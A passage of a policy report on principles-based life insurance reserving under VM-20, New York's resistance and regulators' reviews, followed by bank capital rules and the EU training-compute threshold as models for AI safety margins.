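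It also required insurers to update their assumptions as experience accumulated, whereas a policy under the old law kept the table from its year of issue. It provided for captives in advance, through a guiding principle that rules out any method, hedge or reinsurance deal that materially cuts the reserve without also cutting the risk.

New York's insurance department sent back 26 comments, and the Academy rejected ten of them outright in its *Response to the New York Insurance Department Comments* (2007). New York wanted insurers to test against economic scenarios that the regulator prescribed. It also wanted to halve the credit an insurer could take for future hedging, meaning trades that offset its market losses, and the actuaries called that limit arbitrary. New York also proposed a penalty reserve for any insurer whose earlier assumptions had proved too optimistic. The actuaries thought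 this back-testing penalty belonged elsewhere in the law.

New York lost several of these arguments in 2007 but later won some of them. The actuaries had wanted to let insurers run their risk models on data up to six months old. New York asked for a limit of three months, which is the limit in the current rule. The actuaries had also called it fundamental that an insurer should model all its policies together, so that gains on one type could offset losses on another in the same scenario. New York wanted major types kept separate, and insurers now do separate calculations for term insurance, universal life with secondary guarantees, and everything else.

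In the 2007 proposal, the only floor under the many-scenario calculation was another modelled figure. In a larger change, the final version added a formula as a floor under both.

### New York's objection and the national vote

The NAIC revised its Standard Valuation Law, the model for states' reserve laws, in 2009. The revised law refers to a Valuation Manual instead of listing tables and interest rates itself, and the NAIC can amend the manual by a large majority without new legislation in every state. The NAIC adopted the manual on 2 December 2012. Duane Morris' *Insurance Regulatory Update* reports that New York, California and Texas opposed the reform.

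A week earlier, Benjamin Lawsky, New York's superintendent of financial services, had written to his fellow regulators that the change would lead to "under-reserving" and more insolvencies, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Life Insurance Shift Worries New York Regulator* (2012). In September 2013 he withdrew New York's support. He called the reform "an unwise move away from reserve requirements that are established by formulas", as ThinkAdvisor's *NY rejects principles-based reserving for life insurers* (2013) quotes him, and accused regulators of outsourcing the job to the companies.

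In 2011, New York complained that many insurers were holding too little in reserve for universal life policies with secondary guarantees, and the NAIC responded with a modified principles-based method for those policies (JD Supra). Only five of the 16 major sellers raised their reserves, according to Insurance Journal's *New York to Opt Out of New Rules for Universal Life Insurance* (2013). Lawsky took this as proof that the principles-based approach did not work.

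It was weaker proof than he suggested. The agreement barred the companies from lowering their reserves, so a company whose reserves did not change might already have held enough. The original complaint also concerned reserves under Guideline AXXX, part of the formula regime. Insurers had found room for interpretation there as well, so the episode counts partly against both regimes.

Connecticut's commissioner, Thomas Leonardi, replied that regulators could order a company to change unreasonable assumptions and recalculate, and that property insurers and most developed countries already worked this way (InvestmentNews' *Life insurers strike back at regulator's claim on cash reserves*). This safeguard works only if regulators can recognise an unreasonable assumption. According to KPMG's *Principle-based reserving update* (2016), New York opposed the change partly because it believed that state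 regulators lacked expertise and that similar methods had contributed to bank failures.

New York tried repairing its formulas instead. *New York Leery Of Principles-Based Reserving* (Postal, 2015) reported that the state cut term reserves by an estimated 30 to 35 percent and reserves for guaranteed universal life by up to 15 percent. The cut to term reserves is the best evidence that insurers had been right that those reserves were too high, because it came from the regulator most suspicious of insurers. It also shows that a regulator can remove excess from a formula without handing the calculation to companies. But the correction came 15 years after Regulation XXX, and by then the captives had grown to hundreds of billions of dollars.

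The national reform needed approval from state legislatures as well as regulators. The manual could take effect only after at least 42 states, accounting for 75 percent of premiums, had passed the revised law. Washington became the 42nd on 31 March 2016 and brought the share to 75.003 percent, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *PBR Reaches VM Threshold* (2016). The manual took effect on 1 January 2017, but insurers could keep using the old formulas for new policies until 2020, when the new method became compulsory.

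### How the VM-20 calculation works

VM-20 is the chapter of the NAIC's *Valuation Manual* (2023) that covers ordinary life policies. It requires up to three calculations for each of three groups of policies.

The insurer calculates the net premium reserve for each policy separately, using a formula that subtracts the present value of future premiums from the present value of future claims. The formula uses prescribed death rates, interest rates and rates at which customers drop their policies. For term insurance, it also sets how much of the premium charged counts each year, such as none in the first year and 90 percent in years two to five. For policies other than term and guaranteed universal life, the net premium reserve is the old formula.

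To calculate the deterministic reserve, the insurer uses its own risk model to project premiums, claims, expenses and investment returns through a single economic scenario, based on prudent estimates.

The stochastic reserve uses the same kind of projection, but over many scenarios for interest rates and share prices. For each scenario, the insurer calculates how much it would need today to cover the worst shortfall along the way. The reserve is the average of the highest 30 percent of these amounts, which actuaries call the conditional tail expectation at the 70 level. If the amounts from ten scenarios were 70, 74, 78, 81, 84, 88, 92, 100, 108 and 122, the stochastic reserve would be 110, the average of the highest three, compared with an average of about 90 for all ten.

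The insurer then combines the figures:

$$\text{Minimum} = NPR + \max\big(0,\ \max(DR, SR) - (NPR - DPA)\big)$$

NPR, DR and SR are the three reserves, and DPA is the deferred premium asset. The formula assumes that customers pay each year's premium all at once, but many pay monthly, so the insurer records the rest of the year's premiums as an asset. Subtracting this asset from the NPR gives the net amount the formula requires the insurer to hold. The modelled reserves raise the requirement only if they exceed that amount.

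| | Net premium reserve | Deferred premium asset | Deterministic reserve | Stochastic reserve | Minimum reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad scenarios are costly | 100 | 5 | 90 | 110 | 115 |
| Bad scenarios are mild | 100 | 5 | 90 | 88 | 100 |
| One-scenario result is high | 100 | 5 | 97 | 88 | 102 |

In the top row, the larger modelled reserve is 110, which exceeds 95 by 15, so the minimum is 115. After subtracting the asset of 5, the insurer holds 110 net, the amount its risk model produced. In the middle row, the larger modelled reserve is 90, which is below 95, so the minimum is the formula reserve of 100. In the bottom row, a modelled reserve of 97 raises the minimum above the formula reserve of 100, because the formula reserve is worth only 95 after subtracting the asset.

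The insurer's own risk model can therefore raise the minimum but not lower it below the formula amount. An insurer in the top row that made its assumptions less cautious could lower its reserve by at most 15. Any larger reduction compared with Regulation XXX has to come from a less cautious formula, and part of it does. For instance, the net premium reserve uses a 2017 mortality table, while Georgia's text of Regulation XXX names the 1980 table.

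The manual also restricts how an insurer builds its risk model. It prescribes the margins on death rates, the cost of bond defaults, and the extra return that risky bonds may earn. An insurer may simplify its calculations only if it can show that the shortcut does not materially understate the reserve, and it may not skip a step. A note on universal life requires insurers to treat a policy designed to disguise a guarantee or exploit a loophole like an ordinary policy with the same guarantee. Regulators evidently expected insurers to game the formula as well as the risk models.

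An insurer can skip the stochastic reserve for policies that pass an exclusion test, which shows that they are not very sensitive to economic conditions. Some kinds of policy can skip the deterministic reserve too, leaving only the formula. A company with less than $300 million a year in ordinary life premiums can apply to keep the old method for most policies, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Life Principle-Based Reserves (PBR) Under VM-20* (2020). Its regulator can refuse. The exemption does not cover universal life with substantial secondary guarantees, which could do a small company the most damage.

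VM-20 applies only to policies issued since the manual took effect. A 30-year term policy from 2010 will stay under Regulation XXX until 2040, so both regimes will remain in use for decades. The NAIC has also begun to extend the new approach to other products. It reached fixed annuities in 2026, and regulators plan to watch whether insurers send less business offshore or to captives as a result (InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators*).

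### New York adds a second floor

New York dropped its opposition to the reform in July 2016, when its new superintendent, Maria Vullo, agreed to adopt it. Insurance Journal's *New York Agrees to 'Principle-Based' Reserving Rule for Life Insurers* (2016) reports that she planned to do so in 2018 and set up an advisory panel that included a consumer advocate and the heads of two large insurers. The state passed its enabling law in December 2018, and the new rules became compulsory in 2020.

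The law kept much of what Lawsky wanted. The superintendent may depart from the Valuation Manual only to require higher reserves. Every principles-based calculation in the state must include a prescribed formula, so New York would keep a floor even if the NAIC dropped its own. The superintendent can also send an outside actuary to examine a company's assumptions at the company's expense.

For term insurance, New York's rule, in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, sets the minimum at the greater of the manual's reserve and 70 percent of what the state's old formula would have required. The insurer has to calculate the 70 percent policy by policy. Suppose the old formula gives 160 for the policies in the table above, so 70 percent of that is 112. In the top row, the manual's 115 is higher, so New York's rule changes nothing. In the middle row, the manual's minimum is 100, so New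 York requires 112.

The second floor, 70 percent of the old formula, is less strict than it sounds because New York had already eased that formula by about a third in 2015. If the easing still applied when the new rule began, the floor would be a little under half of what the state required for term policies before 2015.

Schirripa (2020), in *New York Implements PBR Plus*, calls New York's approach a hybrid and reports insurers' worry that running both systems would raise their costs. Schirripa's sharper criticism concerns variable annuities, retirement policies whose value moves with the markets. New York prescribes assumptions about how these customers will behave, which can differ greatly from what they actually do. An insurer then has to choose between hedging its real liabilities and hedging the reserve it must report to the state. If it hedges the reserve, it can end up less protected,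 even though the rule was meant to add safety.

New York's legislature gave the arrangement an end date. The section of the law that allows principles-based reserves expires on 7 December 2028.

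## What principles-based reserving has produced

The NAIC commissioned a forecast of the new reserves before it adopted the Valuation Manual. In 2011 the consultancy Towers Watson had insurers calculate reserves for some of their policies under a draft of VM-20 and compare them with the formula reserves. ThinkAdvisor reported preliminary results showing that term reserves would fall by about 40 percent and reserves for guaranteed universal life would rise by about 20 percent. After reinsurance, over five years of sales, term reserves would fall by half and guaranteed universal life reserves would rise by about 7 percent. Whole life reserves would hardly change.

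These averages hid large differences between companies. Two of the consultants, Dieck and Erkis (2012), reported the final results from 35 insurers in *NAIC Impact Study Provides Early Look at Potential Impacts*. For guaranteed universal life, one insurer's new reserve was 58 percent of its formula reserve and another's was 219 percent. Product design explained part of the gap, and each company's own assumptions and margins explained much of the rest. Raising assumed death rates by 10 percent, for example, raised the term reserve by an average of 33 percent.

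The insurers' trade association paid for a parallel analysis, Rudolph (2012), in *VM-20 Impact Study Compendium*, which shows where the figures came from. The companies' many-scenario calculations generally set the requirement for guaranteed universal life, but the formula floor generally set it for term insurance because the companies' risk models usually gave lower figures. The reserve fell by more than half in 31 of the 50 term calculations that Rudolph charted from ten companies. The forecast fall in term reserves therefore came largely from a new, less cautious formula, and company judgment played a small part.

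Regulators then changed the draft. The Society of Actuaries' *Discussion of Impact of PBR being Primarily on Competitive Term and ULSG* attributes some of the changes to the study. The insurers' association retested the revised rules for term and guaranteed universal life in July 2012, according to The Financial Reporter (2012). The 2011 figures therefore describe a version of VM-20 that never took effect, and they show the direction of change more reliably than its size.

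### Reserves and prices since 2017

Most of what actuaries have published about the new reserves since then comes from pricing hypothetical products, with a few surveys of insurers. *Impact of VM-20 on Life Insurance Product Development* (Fedchak, Keating and colleagues, 2017), a Society of Actuaries study, priced the same products under the old and new rules. Term insurance became more profitable because its reserves fell, as forecast. The profitability of guaranteed universal life changed little, because a smaller tax deduction largely offset the benefit of a lower reserve.

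They also priced products for insurers that had gotten around the old formula by financing their reserves under Guideline 48, the NAIC's rule for captives. In this comparison, insurers that gave up the financing when VM-20 replaced the formula earned less, because they lost a tax benefit.

Small insurers had little to gain either. One found that its death records were too sparse to count under VM-20, and that its reserves would be no lower than under Regulation XXX. Its question prompted *Practical Analysis of PBR Mortality Credibility for Term Insurance* (Hasham, Ekblad and colleagues, 2019), which used a pricing model to measure the value of good data. An insurer with very extensive records had to add a margin of about 2.5 percent to its death rates, and an insurer with no credible records had to add about 15.5 percent. The old formula's built-in caution was equivalent to a margin of about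 17.5 percent. The modeled return on the product was 8.0 percent for the insurer with the best data and 6.3 percent for the one with no credible data, barely more than under the old formula.

VM-20 therefore gives insurers more credit for evidence than for judgment. A similar rule for AI would at first keep nearly every developer close to the prescribed margin, because nobody has a long record of the relevant harms.

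Hasham and colleagues also found that the formula floor could start to set the reserve later in a policy's life. An insurer updates its own death rates as people live longer, which lowers the modelled reserve, while the floor keeps the mortality table it started with. Insurers seem to plan for this. *Term Life Insurance Survey Results* (Friedrich and Saip, 2022) covers a 2021 survey of 34 term insurers, 18 of which reported the reserves they used to price new designs. Fourteen used the higher of the floor and the deterministic reserve, and one used the highest of all three reserves. The other three used the floor alone, as if their modelled reserves would never exceed it. The survey covers pricing, so it doesn't show how often the floor sets the reserve an insurer reports.

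Customers did not obviously gain much. The average premium on a term policy fell slightly to $1,324 in 2018, but buyers may have got less cover for each dollar, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Average Term Life Premium Falls* (2020). That was only the second year of a three-year transition, so many policies were still under the old formula. Among the insurers in Milliman's *Term life insurance issues* (2021), sales rose slightly, from $1.30 billion of premium in 2018 to $1.38 billion in 2020. Just over half of those insurers missed their profit goals for term insurance in 2020, mainly because expenses were higher than planned. The effect on prices was probably small partly because many of the largest sellers had already used captives to avoid much of the old formula's cost.

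### Products built around the reserve

In 2017, none of the 14 companies that Fedchak, Keating and colleagues interviewed had worked out how to redesign a product for the new rules. *Pricing considerations, opportunities, and product design under the VM-20 framework* (Fedchak, Laverty and Sobel, 2020) showed how companies could do so.

For guaranteed universal life, the floor depends on how fully the customer has funded the guarantee. Some policies measure this by adding up the premiums paid, so the floor rises as the funding level climbs towards 100 percent. Others use a shadow account, a notional balance from which the insurer deducts charges. If the insurer sets those charges almost as high as the premium, the balance stays small and the floor stays low. Fedchak, Laverty and Sobel priced two policies with the same premium, death benefit and length of guarantee. The shadow-account version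 earned the insurer 12.1 percent and the other earned 7.7 percent.

They presented this as a chance to design products around customers' needs without an uneconomic floor. It also meets the definition of gaming, because the insurer lowers the requirement by rewording a promise without changing its cost. The weakness was in the formula part of the new regime. The researchers reported that insurers and regulators had discussed the unequal treatment but did not seem to consider it urgent.

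The modelled part has a different weak point, the insurer's assumption about how many customers will drop their policies. Customers who drop a guaranteed policy early never claim on it, so an insurer that expects more of them to leave expects to pay less. The old formula left this expectation out of the reserve, but VM-20 includes it. Fedchak, Laverty and Sobel calculated the insurer's return on one policy under three assumptions about how many customers would leave.

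| Customers assumed to leave early | Return under the old formula | Return under VM-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 10.8% | 11.1% |
| More | 11.5% | 18.5% |
| Most | 12.5% | 27.2% |

Under the old formula, the most optimistic assumption added less than 2 points to the return. Under VM-20 it added 16, because it reduced both the expected claims and the reserve the insurer had to hold. These figures are illustrative and cover one type of customer, but they show how strong the temptation to be optimistic is. If more customers stay than the insurer assumed, it must pay more claims and raise its reserve.

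### What regulators found in the 2023 and 2024 reports

Every insurer that uses the new method must file a yearly report explaining its risk model, and a working group of state regulators reviews these reports through the NAIC. The NAIC's *2023 Principle-Based Reserves (PBR) Review Report* states that many of its findings were similar to those of earlier years and that many insurers' reports had sections the reviewers could not fully follow. The *2024 Principle-Based Reserves (PBR) Review Report* repeats both statements.

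State regulators explained the details at two webinars. At the first, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *PBR Boot Camp* (2024), they again discussed the temptation in the table above. An insurer might find that 5 percent of its universal life customers leave each year, but only 1 percent of those with lifetime guarantees do. The regulators warned insurers not to apply the 5 percent rate to everyone.

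The regulators also reminded insurers to check their risk models against actual results, including at least one year with both modeled and actual results. Insurers could not skip the check on the grounds that they had too few of the policies to matter, since they need a working method before the policies become numerous. Where an insurer's data were less relevant to the risk, the regulators had seen margins from 2 to 10 percent. They asked insurers to explain their choice of margin and any change since the previous year, but did not prescribe a figure within that range.

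Regulators commented on expenses in both years. In 2024 they asked for better support for assumptions about how fast costs would rise. At the second webinar, described in the American Academy of Actuaries' *PBR* (2025), they observed that companies often tied this assumption to general inflation, although some companies' costs per policy had risen significantly over the past five to ten years. An insurer that uses general inflation when its own costs have risen faster is choosing the less cautious evidence.

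Hedging is harder to review, because the reserve depends on trades that the insurer hasn't made yet. For annuities, the regulators handle this with a formula that limits how much credit an insurer can take:

$$SR = A + E \times \max(0,\ B - A)$$

A is the stochastic reserve if the insurer's future hedging goes as planned, and B is the reserve if essentially only its current hedges count. E is an error factor between 5 and 100 percent. In a hypothetical example, A is $100 million and B is $140 million. An insurer with a risk model that captures every feature of its hedging may set E at 5 percent and hold $102 million. An insurer that starts hedging a new product after thorough trial runs must use at least 30 percent and hold at least $112 million. An insurer that has changed its strategy without a year's experience or thorough trial runs must use 100 percent and hold $140 million.

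The company chooses E and must support it with back-testing over at least the latest 12 months. Regulators still had to ask for fuller evidence at the second webinar, including tests of how the reserve changes with E. The approach would suit AI. A regulator could require the full prescribed allowance for weak elicitation until a developer's past tests prove accurate, then permit a smaller one.

For the 2024 reports, the regulators also listed disclosures that companies commonly missed. Some companies stated that their figures matched their published accounts but didn't demonstrate it. Some left out required details of their hedging, or the combined effect of the shortcuts in their calculations. Others may have thought shortcuts were harmless because the formula floor was the highest of the three reserves, but the regulators rejected that reasoning because a different reserve could become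 the highest later.

These findings show that companies are slow to learn how to write a justification that a reviewer can follow. The 2024 reports came seven years after the manual took effect, from companies that had calculated reserves for decades. The findings are not evidence that reserves are too low, because a badly explained assumption can still be sound.

### Guideline 53 and optimistic investment returns

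An insurer can also lower its reserve by assuming its investments will earn more. Many insurers have bought complex assets that promise higher returns, such as collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which are slices of a pool of company loans. The main uncertainty is how much of the extra return will remain after defaults. At the 2024 webinar, regulators warned against basing that estimate on the last three to five years, which had been very favourable for some of these assets.

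The NAIC adopted Guideline 53 in 2022 to address such assumptions. It covers the yearly test in which an insurer's actuary checks that the assets will be enough to pay the claims, so it applies well beyond VM-20. It does not cap the returns insurers can assume. Larger insurers must disclose the returns they expect from complex assets and how they allow for the risk, and NAIC staff compare the answers across companies. The regulator in an outlier's home state then raises the matter with the company.

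*NAIC regulators* (Hilton, 2025) reports that the review group identified about 10 percent of insurers as outliers. The share of insurers assuming a net spread above 3 percent on CLOs, which is the extra return over safe bonds after defaults and costs, fell from 38 percent in the 2023 filings to 17 percent a year later. Fred Andersen, Minnesota's chief life actuary, told fellow regulators that there was no "dire need" for a prescribed limit.

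This is the best evidence in the insurance record that supervisors can move companies' assumptions without a formula. The comparison worked quickly, and it used data from across the industry, which no single company has. But it can identify only companies that are more optimistic than their peers, so it would miss an industry that was too optimistic as a whole. A fall in the spreads on offer may also have lowered the assumptions. Andersen acknowledged another view, that regulators should examine the risk of extreme losses on the assets even where the assumed return is modest.

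Tomasz Serbinowski of Utah's insurance department objected that the projections run for 40 years, while no actuary can guarantee that the company's managers will keep to the stated investment strategy for even five. Rachel Hemphill, the chief actuary at the Texas department, replied that a company still has a plan, and that regulators learn something from seeing it.

Meanwhile, insurers kept moving liabilities off their own books. The reserves they passed to reinsurers rose from $710 billion in 2019 to $1.3 trillion in 2023, according to Fitch Ratings figures that Hilton quotes. The offshore part nearly quadrupled, to more than $450 billion. VM-20 became compulsory during this period, but the totals include other products and older policies, so they aren't evidence that it caused the growth. Still, insurers continued the practice after VM-20 replaced the formula for new life policies. The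 NAIC's new guideline on reserves sent offshore uses the same method as Guideline 53, with disclosure first and follow-up afterwards.

### How prescription came back

The original idea of principles-based reserving was that an insurer would analyse its own risks and hold a reserve of the right size. Birdsall, Strommen and Hartman (2020), three actuaries writing for the Society of Actuaries, recall in *Principle-Based Reserves Simplified Methods* that this idea "gradually morphed" into requirements more complex than the formulas it was meant to replace. They describe two worries about a method they had proposed: that each company's actuary would decide how uncertain the assumptions were, and that the actuary could manipulate the assumptions. They trace the prescribed assumptions in VM-20 to these concerns.

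Each prescription added its own margin of caution. Regulators have consistently aimed for a reserve that would be enough in about 80 to 85 percent of possible futures, but they never calculate a single margin for that target. Instead, an insurer adds a margin to each important assumption, follows prescribed assumptions that contain hidden margins, and then averages the results of the worst 30 percent of its scenarios. One hidden margin is the ban on assuming that people will live longer in future. In Rudolph's data on the 2011 draft, this ban raised the deterministic reserve for term insurance by an average of 87 percent.

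The invented AI developer in the first section faced the same problem when deciding whether to add its three allowances or combine them by a statistical rule. The Valuation Manual lets insurers reduce the margins they set themselves, because bad outcomes do not all happen together, but the hidden margins remain at full size. The total can therefore exceed the target, as Birdsall and colleagues point out.

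The economic scenarios show that a prescribed input takes time and resources to maintain. VM-20 came with an official scenario generator, a computer program that produces possible paths for interest rates and share prices. In 2017 the American Academy of Actuaries told regulators that it lacked the resources to do more than keep the program in its existing form. Regulators also became concerned that the generator produced too few long periods of low interest rates, which are among the worst conditions for a life insurer. The NAIC chose a vendor for a replacement in 2020, began field tests in 2022 and adopted the new generator in August 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and insurers may phase it in over three years for life policies and variable annuities.

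A company that sees a flaw in its own risk model can correct it within a year, but a flaw in a shared program affects every company that relies on it until regulators agree on a replacement. The new rules account for this by having the NAIC recalibrate the generator every five years and by letting insurers use a different one that does not materially understate their reserves.

VM-22, the chapter that extends the approach to fixed annuities, took effect the same day. According to Cueto's *VM-22 guidelines set to reshape annuity reserving* (2025), it becomes compulsory in 2029, and insurers can keep using the old annuity formula until then. WTW's *Navigating VM-22 implications for actuarial practice reserves and pricing* (2025) describes separate categories for annuities that build up savings, annuities that pay out an income, and reinsurance against customers living longer than expected.

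The chapter included prescriptions from the start. An insurer without credible assumptions of its own must add an amount calculated on the regulators' assumptions. The rules also limit the riskiness of the bonds an insurer may assume it will buy in future. The limit is a compromise between a proposal from the American Academy of Actuaries and the earlier limits. Each contract that reinsures against long lives needs a reserve of at least 2 percent of the coming year's payments, or $1 million on payments of $50 million. Unlike the formula, the principles-based method lets each company use its own assumptions, so the two companies in a reinsurance deal could calculate materially different reserves for it. The regulators gave this as a reason for caution with this kind of reinsurance at the 2025 webinar.

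VM-22 also follows an older rule of thumb. Birdsall and colleagues explain that the manual already required variable annuity reserves of at least the cash surrender value, the amount customers could take out if they left today. That floor is hard to game because it requires no forecast, and it overrides any risk model that predicts most customers will stay.

Some changes have given insurers more room while keeping the regulator's number as a limit. From 2026, an industry table of how many guaranteed universal life customers will leave limits an insurer's assumption for certain policies. Previously, the insurer had to use the table's figures. Regulators made a similar change to the quality of bonds an insurer must assume it will buy. In the other direction, an insurer must now raise the death rates in the formula floor if its own experience, with margins, is materially worse than the prescribed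 table, but it cannot lower them if its experience is better.

### What the new reserves have yet to face

No severe and prolonged stress has tested these reserves. The oldest policies under VM-20 date from 2017, and many of them carry guarantees that last 20 or 30 years or for life. COVID-19 raised death rates, but the worst period was short. In late 2024 regulators were still asking insurers how they had allowed for deaths that remained above normal in some age groups. Interest rates rose sharply from late 2021, and higher rates generally reduce the reserves that insurers calculate.

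The dangerous case is a long period of low interest rates in which defaults and deaths are also high. Rudolph's data suggest that a 1-percentage-point fall in interest rates would raise the stochastic reserve for guaranteed universal life by 13 percent on average. Dieck and Erkis reported a 33 percent increase for a rise in death rates. Together, these results imply that worsening conditions could raise reserves quickly at many companies at once. Insurers would then need more money just when investors were least willing to supply it.

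When Fedchak, Keating and colleagues interviewed companies in 2017, many were already worried about unpredictable reserves, although one saw an advantage in being able to react faster than before. Under the old formula, the reserve on an existing policy would have followed its fixed schedule throughout the crisis. Insurers would have avoided a sudden demand for money, but regulators would have had no warning from the reserve that claims were outpacing it.

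## The case for prescribed formulas

Supporters of prescribed formulas can point to insurance, where regulators who set out to replace a formula ended up restoring much of it. They argue that a margin every firm calculates the same way is easy to check, treats firms equally and leaves little to dispute. They also argue that a formula is more reliable than a risk model when there is little data to build the model from. The evidence for this last claim comes mainly from banking.

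The concern that developers will argue down safety requirements is prominent in the AI debate. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. ARI wants the government to set mandatory standards and treats principles as only a starting point. A mandatory standard need not include a number, but a numerical standard is harder to argue down because an official can check compliance by subtraction.

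The Bank of England's *Constraining discretion in bank regulation*, from 2013, compares bank regulation to two scandals in which people graded their own work. Teachers in Chicago altered their pupils' test answers, and bankers misreported the figures behind LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. The paper proposes tighter limits on discretion as a remedy.

Equal treatment is a reason to prefer formulas, because judgment is expensive and large firms can more easily pay for it. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that only larger German banks took on the cost of running their own approved risk models, and that those banks' capital requirements then fell. Under a formula, a large AI developer gains much less from having more statisticians and lawyers.

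### Haldane and Madouros on simple rules

The best-known argument for simple rules is the Bank of England paper *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), by Andrew Haldane, then the Bank's executive director for financial stability, and his colleague Vasileios Madouros. The title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee by following one visual cue and ignoring the wind and the spin.

Their subject was bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before anyone else loses out. Capital is a bank's safety margin, and regulators measure it in two main ways:

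$$\text{leverage ratio} = \frac{E}{\sum A_i} \qquad\qquad \text{risk-weighted ratio} = \frac{E}{\sum w_i A_i}$$

E is the bank's capital, A is the amount of each type of asset, and w is a weight for how risky that type is. Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital, $50 billion of government bonds with a weight of 0, and $50 billion of business loans with a weight of 100 percent. Its leverage ratio is 4 percent and its risk-weighted ratio is 8 percent. If the bank's own risk model then lowers the weight on business loans to 50 percent, the risk-weighted ratio doubles to 16 percent, while the leverage ratio stays at 4 percent.

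Haldane and Madouros begin with the size of the calculation. Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital, let banks calculate the weights with internal risk models. According to the legal scholar James Kwak's summary of the paper (Kwak 2012), those models can contain millions of estimated parameters.

The next premise is that banks estimate risks from a short stretch of history, which may not resemble the future. A risk model with many parameters and few data overfits: it fits chance features of its sample, such as a run of calm years, and carries them into its forecasts. A rule with little or nothing to estimate can't overfit, so it can forecast better even though it ignores relevant information. Haldane and Madouros give examples from outside banking. Picking the tennis player whose name more people recognise predicts the winner of a match better than the official rankings do,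 and an investor does better by splitting money evenly among types of asset than by calculating the ideal mix from past returns.

They also argue that complex rules cost a lot to follow and encourage people to focus on satisfying the rule instead of managing the risk. They conclude from all this that regulators should not answer the complexity of modern finance with complex regulation.

### Which measure predicted bank failures

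Haldane and Madouros tested the argument on banks that had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. They asked which measurements from before the financial crisis would have identified the banks that later failed or would have failed without government help. The leverage ratio predicted failure at the 1 percent level of statistical significance, but the risk-weighted ratios did not predict it. If leverage had nothing to do with failure, a link that strong would appear by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

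The result did not hold for a much larger sample of smaller US banks, which provided plenty of data for fitting the complex measures. But when Haldane and Madouros fitted their measures to only part of that sample and used them to predict the rest, the simple ones again did better. Simple measures therefore do better when data are scarce, but lose their advantage as data accumulate.

Data on harm from frontier AI are also scarce. Haldane and Madouros could choose the leverage ratio because they had a list of failed banks to check it against, but no such list exists for AI models. Their argument therefore supports using a simple measure without showing whether it should be computation, a test score or the number of users.

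Their test was also retrospective. There was no international leverage requirement in 2006, so many banks had no reason to make their leverage ratio look good, and a measure can lose its predictive power once firms must meet it. The Roosevelt Institute's *Why Banking Leverage Requirements Are Not Enough* describes how a bank can buy assets that are themselves built on borrowed money, such as slices of a pool of debts, and take on far more risk without changing its leverage ratio. It can do this whatever minimum ratio the regulator sets.

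Later work by Bank of England staff supports a milder version of the argument. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) found that simple indicators often beat complex ones at predicting which banks failed in the crisis. Its simulations suggest that simple methods do best when data are limited or when a few extreme events cause much of the damage, and both conditions plausibly apply to AI. However, a short decision tree, which combined several indicators in a sequence of yes-or-no questions, performed only about as well as standard statistical methods, though it was easier to understand.

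Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) looked at how strict requirements on the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and a funding ratio would each have to be to catch 85 percent of the banks that failed. The funding ratio measures whether a bank has enough money that lenders and depositors are unlikely to withdraw suddenly.

| Requirement needed to catch 85% of failures | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio | Funding ratio |
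|---|---|---|---|
| Each used alone | 5.00% | 9.04% | 109% |
| All three together | 4.15% | 5.52% | 76% |

With all three in force, the regulator can set each one lower. This weakens the case for relying on a single number and leaves a role for the risk-weighted ratio, which Haldane and Madouros distrusted. It also suggests that crude formulas are more tolerable when the regulator uses several that fail in different ways.

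One of Haldane's five policy lessons was that supervisors should rely less on rules and more on judgment, with more experienced staff and a smaller rulebook. He objected to letting banks' elaborate risk models set the requirement. Anyone who quotes the paper in favour of a 25-point margin for AI should accept that its authors also wanted a supervisor who could consider more than the number.

### The training-compute threshold

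The best-known formula in AI regulation is the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations in training. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that a general-purpose AI model above this threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold determines which developers must keep a safety margin, but not how large the margin must be. But some proposals would ban training above a set amount of computation, which would make the limit itself a safety margin.

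*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the main case for the threshold. More computation tends to reduce an AI model's errors in training, fewer errors tend to mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to mean more risk. These links are loose, so Heim and Koessler call computation a very crude proxy for risk. They prefer it because a regulator can get the figure early and cheaply.

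The computation used to train an AI model is the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations in a week at full speed, so reaching $10^{25}$ would take some 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 chips for ten weeks. A developer can estimate the total before training begins from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, and has reason to get it right, since a large run costs millions of dollars. Capability tests can't be run until the model exists, but a regulator can use the estimate to require precautions, such as protection against theft, while the model is still in training.

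*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two AI models of that name, shows how easy it can be to check a model against a prescribed threshold. The developer applied the EU's hardware-based method to each stage of training and arrived at $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations for the larger model, about a twentieth of the threshold. Even if every chip had run at full speed throughout, the total would have been only $7.1 \times 10^{23}$. The developer measured how hard its chips had worked, which gave a figure 2.2 times as high as assuming a flat 30 percent of full speed. That difference doesn't matter so far below the threshold, but a developer close to it could use the lower assumption to stay under.

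Outsiders could in principle catch such a choice. Heim and Koessler point out that companies that rent out computing power can confirm how much a developer used without seeing its data or designs. But existing regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

The threshold also exempts small firms. At the optimistic rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, $10^{25}$ operations cost about $7 million and $10^{26}$ about $70 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes this exemption as a main advantage and favours $10^{26}$, which a US executive order used until the government revoked the order.

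### Drift and avoidance

A fixed computation threshold goes out of date. The computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so if a leading run only just reaches the threshold, leading runs two years later would use 16 times that much. The computation a dollar buys also doubles roughly every two years, which brings smaller firms within reach of the threshold. Both trends push more AI models over it, including some that are no longer remarkable. But better algorithms need less computation to reach a given ability, so more dangerous AI models can appear below it. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that it isn't obvious whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold.

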